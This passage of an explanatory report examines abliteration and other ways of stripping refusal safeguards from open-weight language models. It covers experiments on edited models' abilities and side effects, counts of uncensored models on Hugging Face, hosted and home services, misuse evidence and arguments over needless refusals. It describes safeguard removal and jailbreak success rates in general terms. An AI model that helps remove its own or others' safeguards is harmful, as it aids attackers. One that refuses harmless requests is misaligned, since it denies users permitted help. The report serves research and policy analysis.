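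To separate willingness from ability, researchers need a task where they can check whether the model succeeded. Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) used one from computer security in *Willing but Unable*. They wanted examples of flawed code to train programs that detect security flaws, but models often refuse to write it. They asked three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models, to introduce a flaw called SQL injection into 70 safe Python programs, 20 of them longer web applications and 50 short pieces of code. SQL injection lets an outsider slip commands into a database. Three automated detectors checked the results, and two of the researchers reviewed everything the detectors flagged.

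| Model size and type of program | Refused before the edit | Succeeded before the edit | Succeeded after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, long | 0.0% | 31.7% | 25.0% |
| 3 billion, short | 6.7% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| 7 billion, long | 73.3% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| 7 billion, short | 4.7% | 94.0% | 89.3% |
| 14 billion, long | 100.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
| 14 billion, short | 100.0% | 0.0% | 96.7% |

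After the edit, no model refused more than 1.7% of the requests. The largest model went from refusing every request to a success rate of about 90% or more. The smallest had rarely refused even before the edit, and its success rate did not improve because it usually couldn't do the task. It often copied the safe program and added a comment, or changed the wrong part of the code.

The largest model's score rose from zero because its refusals had counted as failures, not because the edit taught it anything. The middle model's results are more direct evidence of this. Before the edit, it succeeded in about 81% of the long-program cases it didn't refuse, and afterward it succeeded in 90% of all long-program cases. It did about as well on the requests it used to refuse as on those it had already accepted.

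The edit revealed that the largest model could do the task, which the smallest model largely could not. Before the edit, the largest model's refusals made it impossible to tell whether it was unwilling or unable. A larger model may therefore refuse more reliably yet be more dangerous once someone removes its refusals.

The experiment covers one family of models and one well-known flaw. The request also included instructions for introducing the flaw, so the task required little specialist knowledge. The two larger models did about equally well, which suggests that the task was too easy to distinguish them. On harder problems, lack of ability may limit edited models much more. Young cites a test by David and Gervais in which an edit raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50.

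### What happens to mathematics

An edit can also make a model less capable. Young's 2025 comparison included 16 models of 7 to 15 billion parameters, but for half of them he recorded only whether the safeguard-removal tools ran. He could compare test scores before and after the edit for only three models, from the DeepSeek, Mistral and Yi families.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Arditi and colleagues had also used, the changes ranged from a gain of 1.51 points to a loss of 18.81. Both extremes came from Yi-1.5-9B, which scored 70.89% unedited and either 72.40% or 52.08% afterwards, depending on how the edit was made. A single score had a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the gain could be noise, but the loss is far too large to be. Mistral's score changed by less than a point under every edit.

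The edit lowered Yi's score by almost 19 points in mathematics, but by only about 1.6 points on exam questions from many subjects and 1.5 on a test of common sense. Young suggests that the parts of the model involved in refusal may overlap with those involved in mathematics. He also mentions a simpler explanation, which is that mathematics problems take several steps, and one early mistake can make the final answer wrong. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and each edited model comes from a single run.

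The newer models in the 2026 study mostly lost less. Young averaged scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions, and the averages for the 42 edited models changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. A few extra edits produced some much worse results. The one that corrected for Gemma 4's design lowered that model's average by 21.4 points and its score on one programming test by 53. The search had accepted this edit because the model's answers to harmless requests still began much as before, but that check covers only the first token and can miss damage later in an answer.

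### Decisions with nothing to refuse

Tests with right and wrong answers reveal little about a model's inclinations, such as how optimistic or cautious it is. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026), an independent researcher, looked for changes in these inclinations using a task unrelated to refusal. The models played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether a share on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall over the following week. Fafuła chose this task because weekly share prices are nearly impossible to predict, so a consistent difference between two models' predictions reflects inclination rather than skill.

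The experiment used a Gemma 4 model, a Qwen3 model, and an edited copy of each. Each model made every prediction five times, for 60 companies over 18 weeks, which gives 5,400 predictions per model and 21,600 in all. For a given company and week, every model received the same analysts' notes and debate transcript. Each response had to include a prediction, a confidence score from 0 to 1, and a sentence acknowledging the evidence against the prediction.

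The unedited models made all 10,800 of their decisions without refusing, so the edit had no refusals to remove. Any difference between a model and its edited copy is therefore a side effect of the edit.

| Change after the edit | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the share would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the admission | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
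| Words of doubt per 100 words of the admission | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |

Both edited models were more optimistic and used fewer words of doubt. Gemma's average confidence hardly changed, but the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. Qwen became clearly more confident. It also looked further ahead more often, choosing a one-week horizon about 55% of the time, down from about 95% before the edit.

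Each model and its edited copy saw the same evidence, so the Warsaw market's rise during most of those weeks can't explain the gap. The edited copies were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell. General damage from the edit is a poor explanation for the gap in Qwen, because its edited copy followed the format and instructions exactly as well as the original. The optimism didn't make either model better at investing.

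Fafuła calls the changes collateral damage to an unrelated mechanism. The changes would be less surprising if the refusal direction partly represents danger, a possibility that Arditi and colleagues left open. A model that represents less danger might well predict that more shares will rise. But this would not explain why Gemma's confidence fell, and Fafuła did not examine the models' activations.

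The optimism result is the most reliable, because he predicted it in writing before collecting the data. His prediction that low-confidence answers would become rarer failed, and he settled on the list of doubt words only after the models had run. During his checks, he also found that the edited Gemma came with an outdated template that garbled its instructions, so he threw out that model's results and collected them again. An earlier pilot study, in which he compressed the two versions of a model in different ways, had suggested a different conclusion about doubt.

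Some doubts remain because one supplier made both edited copies and has not fully published its procedure, and the study covers only one task, in Polish. The study also lacks a comparison with an equally large edit along an unrelated direction, so the extra optimism could come from disturbing the weights at all rather than from removing refusal. Whatever the cause, an edited copy used to make decisions decides differently from the original model, even on subjects that neither would refuse to discuss.

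### Whether the damage makes edited models harmless

These losses leave a few edited models too damaged to matter. One version of Gemma 4 lost 53 points on a programming test, which makes it a poor tool for writing malicious software. Someone who downloads an edited model at random may get one like it.

The risk depends on the best edited copy available, rather than on the worst or average result. Whoever edits a model can run ordinary tests on each version, discard one that has lost 19 points in mathematics and publish one that has lost almost nothing. The public edited copies of Olmo 3.1 and Qwen3.8 show that versions with so little loss exist.

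The claim also relies on the wrong comparison. An edited model may be slightly worse than the original at most tasks, but the original gives no help with a harmful task when it refuses. Carleo and colleagues' largest model would therefore still have been far more useful to an attacker after losing several points. Some kinds of damage also do little to prevent misuse. A model that is worse at school mathematics or too optimistic about Polish shares could still write a threatening letter.

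The argument is stronger for long tasks, where a model must get many steps right and small errors add up. Standard tests are short and rarely measure this. On long tasks, the original model's ability probably matters more than the damage from the edit, as it did for the 3-billion-parameter model that failed at most of the long programs both before and after the edit removed its refusals.

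## The count of uncensored models on Hugging Face, 2024 to 2026

Thousands of edited models are public, including the eight that Young tested. Most are on Hugging Face, where anyone with an account can open a repository, a page that holds a model's files and a description of them. Five counts since 2025 range from about 6,000 to about 12,000 uncensored models there. Later counts aren't always higher, because they measure different things.

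### How 10a Labs searched

The most detailed count is *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, which the security research firm 10a Labs published in September 2026. It covers repositories that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. The firm searched for 55 terms that suggest removed safeguards, some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything published by 15 accounts known for making uncensored models. This produced 17,727 candidates.

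GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then sorted the candidates. It classed 3,471 repositories as original uncensored models, meaning the publisher had removed the safeguards by abliteration, fine-tuning or a related method. Another 8,164 were compressed copies of uncensored models, 547 were merges, which blend the weights of several models, and 178 were datasets of harmful training material. The remaining 30.3% were false hits.

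Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting against human judgments, so its error rate is unknown. Confusing originals with copies would matter most. There are 2.4 copies for every original in these figures, but if 5% of those copies were misclassified originals, the ratio would fall to 2.0.

10a Labs also reports no tests of whether the models comply with harmful requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested 20 modified models and 5 ordinary ones on 50 such requests. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average and the ordinary ones with 19.2%. The 20 modified models were mostly large, recent examples from different families rather than a random sample. Still, the result suggests that the label "uncensored" is usually accurate, though such a model may refuse one harmful request in five.

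### What a compressed copy is

Developers usually store each of a model's weights as a 16-bit number, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes. Quantization, the usual form of compression, rounds the weights so that each needs fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values. If those values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.33 becomes 0.3 and a weight of −0.47 becomes −0.5. Actual methods choose the steps more cleverly but save a similar amount of space. The file shrinks to roughly 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can handle.

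Compressing an uncensored model by rounding its weights makes it somewhat less accurate, but it does not bring the refusals back. Rounding changes each weight slightly and does not restore what the edit removed. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by putting 55 harmful requests to a random sample of 12 compressed uncensored models and to their uncompressed versions. The compressed models answered 68.1% of the requests without using a stock refusal phrase, compared with 71.9% for the uncompressed versions. Counting refusal phrases is unreliable for small differences, but it would have detected a general return of refusals.

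A compressed copy is a complete model that runs without the original, so deleting the original doesn't affect copies that other people have published. To remove the model from public view, Hugging Face would have to find every copy, often under a different name. Some copies are also on services it doesn't control. 10a Labs points to Ollama, a separate service for downloading models and running them locally, and Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the uncensored models they had identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms.

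Not every model has copies that would survive its deletion. One producer's 192 originals have about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, while all the other originals average 1.9. These averages don't show how many originals have no copies, and deleting one of those may remove it for good.

According to Sokhansanj, further edits, fine-tuning and merging work much worse on a model that is already compressed. Deleting the uncompressed version of an edited model therefore inconveniences people who want to build on it, even if compressed copies remain. But they can usually repeat the edit on the developer's own release, which is still available.

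### Many producers, few copiers

At least 1,055 accounts have published originals, and 61% of them published only one. At least 1,011 accounts have published copies, but three made 52% of all the copies. The largest, which made 2,905, is partly automated and takes requests from the public, with about 3,000 discussions so far. Only 24% of the accounts that published originals also publish copies. 10a Labs saw no sign that the two groups coordinate, and the copiers use models that are already public.

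10a Labs concludes from this that changes at a few copiers would affect availability more than similar changes at the producers. That is true of the copies in the count, but it may not last. Other accounts could take over, because compression is routine and Lin and colleagues list several public tools for it, including a Hugging Face service. The account with the second most copies, 936, has since disappeared from the platform. 10a Labs writes that the account's models persist as further copies elsewhere, but does not count them.

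Copiers also serve people who have no interest in uncensored models. The third-largest account has published more than 26,000 models, and only 364 of them are uncensored copies in this count. Shutting down that account would mostly remove ordinary models.

### What automation changed

Between January 2024 and October 2025, producers published about 89 originals a month. Heretic, a program that automates abliteration, came into use in November 2025. Over the next four and a half months, producers published about 338 originals a month, nearly four times as many. Heretic accounted for 132 originals in November, or 55.5% of that month's total, and for 54% of those published in the first quarter of 2026.

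The number of producers also rose, from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. People who used the new program published an average of 4.6 models each, and 48.7% of them published only one, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning. One account used the program on models from 72 different families in 79 days.

The program probably doesn't explain the whole increase. If it produced about 54% of the 338 originals a month, other methods produced about 155, which is also well above 89. The program may have produced some of those 155 too, because 21% of the originals in the full count have no indication of how their makers removed the safeguards. Production was also growing before the program existed. Sokhansanj found that monthly releases of uncensored models accelerated in the second half of 2024, though growth had slowed by the late summer of 2025, changes that an average over 22 months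 doesn't show.

The counting method may also exaggerate the increase. 10a Labs dated each repository by when it appeared, but could only find those that still existed when it searched. Older repositories had more time to disappear, so the early months may be undercounted. None of this easily explains how one program's share of the originals rose from zero in October to more than half in November. The program clearly changed how people remove refusals, but it is less certain how many of the additional models would have existed without it.

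Many producers of abliterated models were already relying on other people's code by March 2025. Lin and colleagues examined 548 such models published up to that month and found that the makers of 180 of them credited one of six publicly available scripts. 10a Labs therefore overstates the change when it writes that before November 2025, removing refusals took a working knowledge of how a model computes its answers.

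### Which models people edit

The capabilities of uncensored models have not necessarily grown as much as their number, because many of the models are small. Models of 3 to 8 billion parameters make up 41% of the repositories 10a Labs found, and the most common size in Sokhansanj's survey was 8.1 billion parameters. A model of that size fits on a good consumer graphics card without compression. But a small model may comply with a harmful request and then fail at the task, like the smallest one Carleo and colleagues tested.

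Producers' choice of base model depends mostly on what developers release. Models from Chinese developers were the basis of 1% of new uncensored repositories in the first quarter of 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. Since then the share has varied between 43% and 51%. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 80% of the repositories based on Chinese models. 10a Labs attributes this to Qwen's wide availability rather than a preference for Chinese models. Two of the most productive accounts still take 69% and 83% of their models from Western developers.

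A model family's share of uncensored repositories is therefore poor evidence of how hard its safeguards are to remove. Microsoft's Phi models fell from 3.5% of these repositories before March 2025 to 1.4% afterwards. Sokhansanj suggests that their refusals may be harder to remove, but producers may instead have found other models more useful. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a test on the models themselves, like Young's.

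### Whether fine-tuning had already done the job

Because fine-tuning came first, abliteration might have given producers a new method without adding much to the supply.

The early figures support this objection. Of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues identified up to March 2025, 1,620 came from training or fine-tuning, about three times the 548 that came from abliteration. Another 744 came from merging, and most of the rest were compressed copies.

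By May 2026, abliterated models on Hugging Face had come to outnumber those made by other methods, according to research by the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center, a US research consortium, cited by WXXI News. The figures from 10a Labs are consistent with this, since one abliteration program accounted for more than half of the new originals in early 2026.

Its figures don't give an exact split between the methods for the whole period. The monthly totals suggest that the program made between a fifth and a quarter of the 3,471 originals. A further 17% are abliterated models whose makers did not name a tool. Abliteration therefore accounts for about two fifths or more of the originals, but the 21% without any label could have been made with either method.

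Output by other means did not fall at first as the new program spread, though it should have if abliteration had only replaced fine-tuning. In November 2025, 132 originals were credited to the program and about 106 were made in other ways. Those 106 alone exceeded the earlier monthly average for all methods combined. The program's models therefore seem to have mostly added to the existing supply.

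Fine-tuning and abliteration increased compliance by similar amounts in the sample that Lin and colleagues tested. Fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests answered without a refusal phrase from 20.6% to 77.6%, a gain of 57 points, and abliteration raised it from 12.5% to 68.0%, a gain of 56 points. With only 12 models for each method, the difference between these gains is too small to be meaningful.

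Abliteration still saves producers from having to find training examples, but plenty are available. Lin and colleagues found 559 datasets that could be used for fine-tuning, 398 with harmful content and 161 with the refusals taken out. Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, such as a style of sexual role-play, which removing a direction cannot do. Some of the most compliant models in Sokhansanj's test combined abliteration with further fine-tuning.

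The objection is right about where the supply came from. Uncensored models would exist in large numbers even if nobody had found the refusal direction. But the objection explains the growth since late 2025 much less well.

### Why the other counts differ

Several other counts define the same terms differently. WXXI News reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the platform hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored".

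| Source | Counted up to | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | March 2025 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories found through keywords | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals published since January 2024 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Compressed copies published since January 2024 | 8,164 |
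| WXXI News | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with one of three tags | Over 6,500 |

The counts in the table fall in 2025, rise and then fall again. Differences in what each source counted explain this better than changes in the supply of models do.

Lin and colleagues' total is high for its early date partly because it includes models never trained to refuse. The most downloaded model on their list is Mistral's first 7-billion-parameter model, an ordinary release without safeguards. Their list also starts in 2022, two years earlier than the 10a Labs list. And their method can find unlabeled uncensored models. They mapped which models and datasets each model came from, then trained a program to infer from those connections whether it was uncensored. A model trained on a dataset of harmful answers, for example, is probably uncensored,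 even if its name doesn't indicate it.

Sokhansanj instead searched model names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored", "jailbreak" and "roleplay". This misses models that don't use those words, and it can include models that still have their safeguards, such as some made for role-play.

The tenfold rise from 600 to over 6,000 is the figure most likely to mislead, because it counts listings rather than separately edited models. The later number almost certainly includes copies. 10a Labs found 3,471 original models, made by all methods, up to early March 2026. Even at 338 more a month, there would have been only about 4,500 by the end of May, and not all of those would have been abliterated.

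Stokel-Walker's figure can't show how much the supply grew after May. It covers three labels, including the new program's name, but is barely higher than the May figure for abliterated models alone. The two counts probably used different methods to match labels. A search by tag also finds only repositories that uploaders tagged, which may be why it returned about half as many as 10a Labs had found four months earlier.

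The best available estimate of how many times someone removed a model's safeguards and published the result is 3,471 up to March 2026. The best available estimate of how many Hugging Face repositories offered an uncensored model is about 12,000, including copies and merges. Both estimates exclude private collections and other platforms, such as China's ModelScope. The number of different original models is lower than either estimate, because many producers edit the same popular releases.

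### Downloads and users

None of these counts measures how many people use uncensored models. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads up to 9 September 2025, but had no figures for 837 of the 8,608 repositories. One person can generate many downloads, for instance by running a model on a newly rented computer each time. Many people can also use a model from a single download if someone makes it available through a website or shares the file. Hugging Face does not publish downloads per user, so there is no reliable way to estimate the number of users from the number of downloads.

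The download total is large but not remarkable for Hugging Face. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an ordinary model, had 38.4 million downloads at the time, almost as many as all the uncensored models in the survey combined. The surveyed models made up well under 1% of the more than two million models on the platform.

Lin and colleagues give an average of 15,461 downloads for each of their 11,598 models, which comes to about 179 million. That is four times Sokhansanj's total, from an earlier date. Much of the difference comes from the ten most downloaded models, which account for about 85 million downloads and are led by the Mistral model that never had safeguards to remove. The higher total is therefore a poor measure of demand for edited models.

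It is also unclear how much people use the compressed copies. Sokhansanj found that repositories labelled as compressed made up 47.5% of the total but received only 10.1% of the downloads, and concluded that most of them are infrastructure that few people use. That would weaken the argument that copies are the main way these models reach users.

The survey's 10.1% figure for compressed models is probably too low, because Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels and counted models without a clear label as uncompressed. The largest account in the survey had 9.2 million downloads, or 21.5% of the total, and 10a Labs ranks the same account first among makers of compressed copies. If most of its repositories are compressed, it alone had more downloads than the survey attributes to all compressed models.

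On GitHub, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications built on these models. These applications are more direct evidence of use than downloads are.

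## Who uses edited models, from a paid service to online crime

Anyone can download an edited model for free, but the largest ones need far more computing power than most people have. Abliteration.ai, a startup in Palo Alto, California, sells access to one of these large models. On 31 August 2026 it launched an edited version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai had released earlier that month. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that the company advertises the model for offensive security work and for testing AI agents, tasks that other models often refuse.

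### An edited model for rent

Abliteration.ai's customers send requests through a browser or from their own software, and the company does not share the edited weights. Because it hosts the model, it can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts.

The company makes little use of these powers. A spokesperson told Wright that its models won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm, and that they can't produce images or video. The company is also working on preventing violence, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. Business customers can add their own rules and keep logs. The company doesn't store prompts or answers for ordinary access, according to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026).

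Abliteration.ai doesn't require standard identity checks either. It argues that they are a poor way to tell legitimate use from abuse, and that access barriers could shut out smaller providers. The first point is fair, because knowing who someone is doesn't show what they plan to do with an answer. But identity checks also deter some abuse, and a company that doesn't verify its customers or keep their prompts will have little to give investigators.

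By the company's own account, testing AI agents, such as those that banks deploy, is one of the first areas of strong demand. A bank might want to know whether a malicious message can make its agent take an unauthorized action, and an ordinary model may refuse to write that message. The company also claims, based on its own benchmarks, that the edit left GLM-5.3's reasoning and coding unchanged. Young's tests make it plausible that any loss was small, but a few of his edits did serious damage, so whether the claim holds depends on how well the company made this edit.

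Anthropic researchers using simple techniques got past the unedited GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The unedited model refused plain requests about as often as Anthropic's own models did. A copy that Anthropic edited refused only 6% of requests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. So the edit mostly saves a skilled attacker some trouble, but it gives more help to someone who would have given up after the first refusal.

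GLM-5.3, the model behind those refusals, built complete attacks on the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 test runs. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders because of this ability, succeeded in 56. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and is calling for regulation. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, also rated GLM-5.3 above other open-weight models on cyber tasks.

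In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026) had already warned of a service like Abliteration.ai's. Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that studies how terrorists use technology, argued that the size of the largest open models is "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property". That barrier disappears as soon as someone with enough servers runs an edited model for others. He imagined this happening in a permissive jurisdiction, but Abliteration.ai's service came from California.

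Abliteration.ai was not the first to sell such access. 10a Labs describes a company that offers 144 models for text, images, video and audio, including mainstream ones such as Claude and Gemini and several uncensored ones. One of the uncensored models is a smaller GLM whose refusals somebody removed with Heretic. The company also paid Eric Hartford, the developer who defended uncensored models in 2023, to make one by both fine-tuning a model and removing a direction.

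### An assistant for the home

In October 2026, the popular YouTuber PewDiePie unveiled an edited model for home users. Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs* describes Ajax as a fine-tuned version of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba. It runs on the user's own computer as an assistant that searches the web and handles email and calendars. Abliteration was a routine step in producing it. PewDiePie removed the model's refusals with Heretic, and planned to train it further, remove the refusals again and then compress it.

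PewDiePie says he drew the line at harm to other people or oneself. On his lawyer's advice, he adds that Ajax is "not designed to provide dangerous actionable instructions". It is unclear what the model actually refuses to do. Abliteration.ai can block a topic with a filter on its own servers, but Ajax has no operator who could do the same. Any limit has to be in the model's weights, which the user can edit again.

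OpenAI banned PewDiePie twice while he was building Ajax. At least one ban was for distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) and was unrelated to refusals. Alibaba had no comparable way to stop him from altering Qwen.

Most people who install Ajax will presumably want help with their email, so the side effects of the edit may matter more to them than the missing refusals. Fafuła found such effects in investment predictions, but nobody has shown whether an edited assistant also handles a calendar or an inbox differently.

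### What developers build

People who run a model at home leave no public record of what they ask it, but developers who build software on uncensored models often publish the code. 10a Labs searched for such code on GitHub, the main code-sharing platform, and found 44,705 candidates. Sorting these left 1,643 applications that include, recommend or default to an uncensored model.

General chatbots make up 37% of these applications. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs account for 16% each, and another 92 projects are for sexual role-play or stories. The code in 110 projects connects to the messaging service Telegram, which lets people with no technical skill talk to an uncensored model in an ordinary chat window.

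10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. It called the other 1,232 ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It had no label for harmless applications, so a program that summarizes documents counts as ambiguous if it runs on an uncensored model.

The malicious label is also broad. It covers applications designed for hacking, fraud or writing malicious software, and applications whose content specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. The 411 projects with this label could therefore include a security tester's hacking program or an erotic chatbot for adults that depends on missing safeguards. An AI classifier sorted the projects in a single pass, and nobody compared its decisions with human judgments or measured its error rate.

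Some projects are hard to interpret as anything but malicious. Nine are dedicated malware generators, and one GitHub user maintains both a hacking assistant and a malware generator built on the same uncensored model. Developers of such projects don't need to change the model further, because they add the malicious functions through instructions, connected tools and the interface.

Even so, publishing a tool doesn't mean that anyone has used it to attack a victim. The 1,643 projects have about 11,600 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like, or an average of seven each. More than a third of the stars belong to 109 projects built on one producer's models, and the other projects average fewer than five each. Most seem to have attracted little attention, though criminals have good reason not to bookmark fraud tools publicly.

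Many of the projects don't use edited models. Hartford's family of models, the first of which he made by fine-tuning, powers 499 of the projects, or 30%. Hartford told 404 Media that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the original project's computing (*Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI*). At least one later model in the family combines fine-tuning with abliteration. The GitHub figures are therefore evidence about uncensored models in general, not a count of uses of the refusal direction.

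The timing supports this. Developers published about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 by late 2025. Growth picked up in mid-2025, several months before Heretic set off the surge in supply. 10a Labs thinks easier installation explains the growth better. Ollama, which can install a model with one command, is mentioned in 43% of the project descriptions, while direct downloads from Hugging Face are mentioned in only 14%.

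That explanation is plausible, but developers may also have been publishing more AI software of every kind. A comparison with applications built on ordinary models would help distinguish between these explanations. The timing does show that the surge of edited models did not start the growth. Another thousand edited models on Hugging Face may make little difference to developers who choose whichever uncensored model is easiest to install.

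### From availability to harm

Reports of misuse vary widely in the strength of their evidence. Some show only that a model will help if asked. Others include someone's stated intent to do harm. Evidence of an attempt is stronger than either, and evidence of actual harm is the strongest.

In a Financial Times investigation summarized by the law firm Akerman, a journalist removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The edited model then answered questions about lethal doses of biological agents and wrote working malicious software. An edited version of Google's Gemma 3 gave advice on dispersing chemical agents. The investigation tested how available edited models are and doesn't measure how often people with worse motives make or use them.

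Hadley's own evidence is mostly of this kind too. Tech Against Terrorism put requests for help with terrorism to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Two of the models were publicly available copies without safeguards, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Each request was a single question with no follow-up, so a persistent user would probably get more help from the ordinary models than these results show.

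Two reports, both from an article by NPR (the US public radio network) carried by WXXI News, describe people who stated an intent to commit crimes. The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, found someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. If true, this was an early step towards an attempt, but it is an anonymous boast, and "uncensored" could refer to a fine-tuned model rather than an edited one. The security company Alice found a user on a cybercrime forum asking how to get past a model's safeguards to make scam calls. Another user recommended Heretic. Nothing indicates whether the first user took the advice or called anyone.

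Lin and colleagues found stronger evidence in 2025. They traced uncensored models to hundreds of malicious applications, whose services included generating child sexual abuse material and malicious code. They also found criminals on underground forums sharing scripts for building cheap alternatives to commercial crime services. Building a criminal service goes beyond stating an intention, so this counts as an attempt, and any abuse material that such a service produced would itself be harm. The evidence still doesn't show that abliteration was responsible, because fine-tuned models were far more common in their data.

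Hadley cites a tracker kept by his organization that lists more than 30 cases in which people got practical help from AI for a real plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. Hadley doesn't attribute any of the cases to an edited model. NPR also reports that people have planned mass violence with popular chatbots whose safeguards were in place.

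To show that an edited model made the difference in a crime, an investigator would have to establish that the offender used one, that its answer contributed to the crime, and that the offender couldn't easily have got that answer from an ordinary model or a search engine. None of these reports establishes all three.

The lack of a confirmed case offers limited reassurance, because the use of an edited model is hard to trace. If someone plans an attack with a hosted chatbot, the company may have a record of the conversation. If they use an edited model at home, the police would have to find the evidence on a seized computer. A service like Abliteration.ai has no stored prompts to hand over. Fraud is even harder to link to an edited model, since victims can rarely tell which program wrote a message. Hadley adds that prosecutions come months or years after the conduct.

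Another, simpler explanation is that attackers often don't need an edited model. In Hadley's test, changing only the stated reason for a request, from an openly harmful purpose to research, raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Only two of the 27 models tested had lost their safeguards, yet 15 gave at least one answer about weapons that went beyond what his team could find online, and nine gave accurate, usable instructions.

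### Whether criminals would want one

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argued in 2026 that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. Terrorists have historically preferred cheap, simple technology that is easy to adapt. Many of the predicted threats remain hypothetical.

Hadley accepts most of this but draws the opposite conclusion. He considers an edited model on a private computer close to an ideal technology for terrorists, because it is cheap and simple and there is no account for a provider to monitor or close.

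He is right about a small edited model, but less so about a large one. GLM-5.3 is neither cheap nor simple to run at home, and renting it again involves a company that could monitor the user. An ordinary chatbot is simpler to use than either option. The privacy he describes comes from running a model locally, whether or not it has been edited. The edit adds reliability, because the user no longer has to find a wording that gets past the model's safeguards.

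For people who radicalize alone, a model's encouragement may matter more than the information it provides. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism consortium, told NPR that some abliterated models respond to bomb plans with cheerful encouragement, and he worries about the effect on someone with no other social contact. Hadley makes a similar point about long conversations, in which a model can remove a hesitation or make a plan seem worth taking seriously. If they are right, asking whether a search engine has the same information misses part of the danger. So far the evidence consists of demonstrations and expert judgment, not measured effects on behaviour.

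### The case for models that don't refuse

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, compares a language model to a search engine and sees criminal use as a consequence of the model being a tool. Hartford similarly told 404 Media that the information is already in the base model. That is true, and it is why developers train models to refuse. If Hadley's team graded the answers correctly, more than half of the models it tested produced something the team's own web searches had not found, which makes the search-engine comparison weaker than it was.

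Weidmann's second argument, which he made to NPR, is that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, the existing power structure will become permanent. This is a serious objection to letting a few companies decide which political or sexual subjects a model may discuss, but a much weaker reason for removing refusals to help with a chemical weapon. An edit meant to let a model discuss those subjects will often remove its refusals to help with weapons as well. Abliteration.ai and PewDiePie both say they keep some limits, so they seem to accept that somebody should set them.

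The complaint about needless refusals has more everyday evidence. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. Wright agrees that excessive refusal is a problem but calls it reckless to remove all the safeguards in response. A developer can also make a model refuse less while keeping some refusals, though users have to wait for that change.

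Security work is the most convincing use. Carleo and colleagues had to edit their largest model before it would write the flawed code they needed. Noam Schwartz, who runs Alice, sees legitimate uses in catching criminals, and Hunter suggests that police could simulate terrorist attacks. Abliteration.ai's co-founder wants defenders to "move as fast as possible" by imitating their opponents. SC Media reports that some security firms value edited models for advanced testing, while others would rather fine-tune an existing model.

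Attackers can use the same abilities. In May 2026, security researchers told NPR that companies using the best closed models for defense might still have an advantage over attackers with open ones. By September, GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos Preview on the Chrome test. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, but acknowledge that defenders also benefit from the model.

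Anthropic instead gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Publishing an unrestricted model would not give defenders this head start. But Anthropic's approach lets the company decide who counts as a defender, which is the kind of control Weidmann objects to. A small security firm that Anthropic leaves out would still have a reason to rent an edited model.

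## OpenAI's gpt-oss and testing a model as if its safeguards were gone

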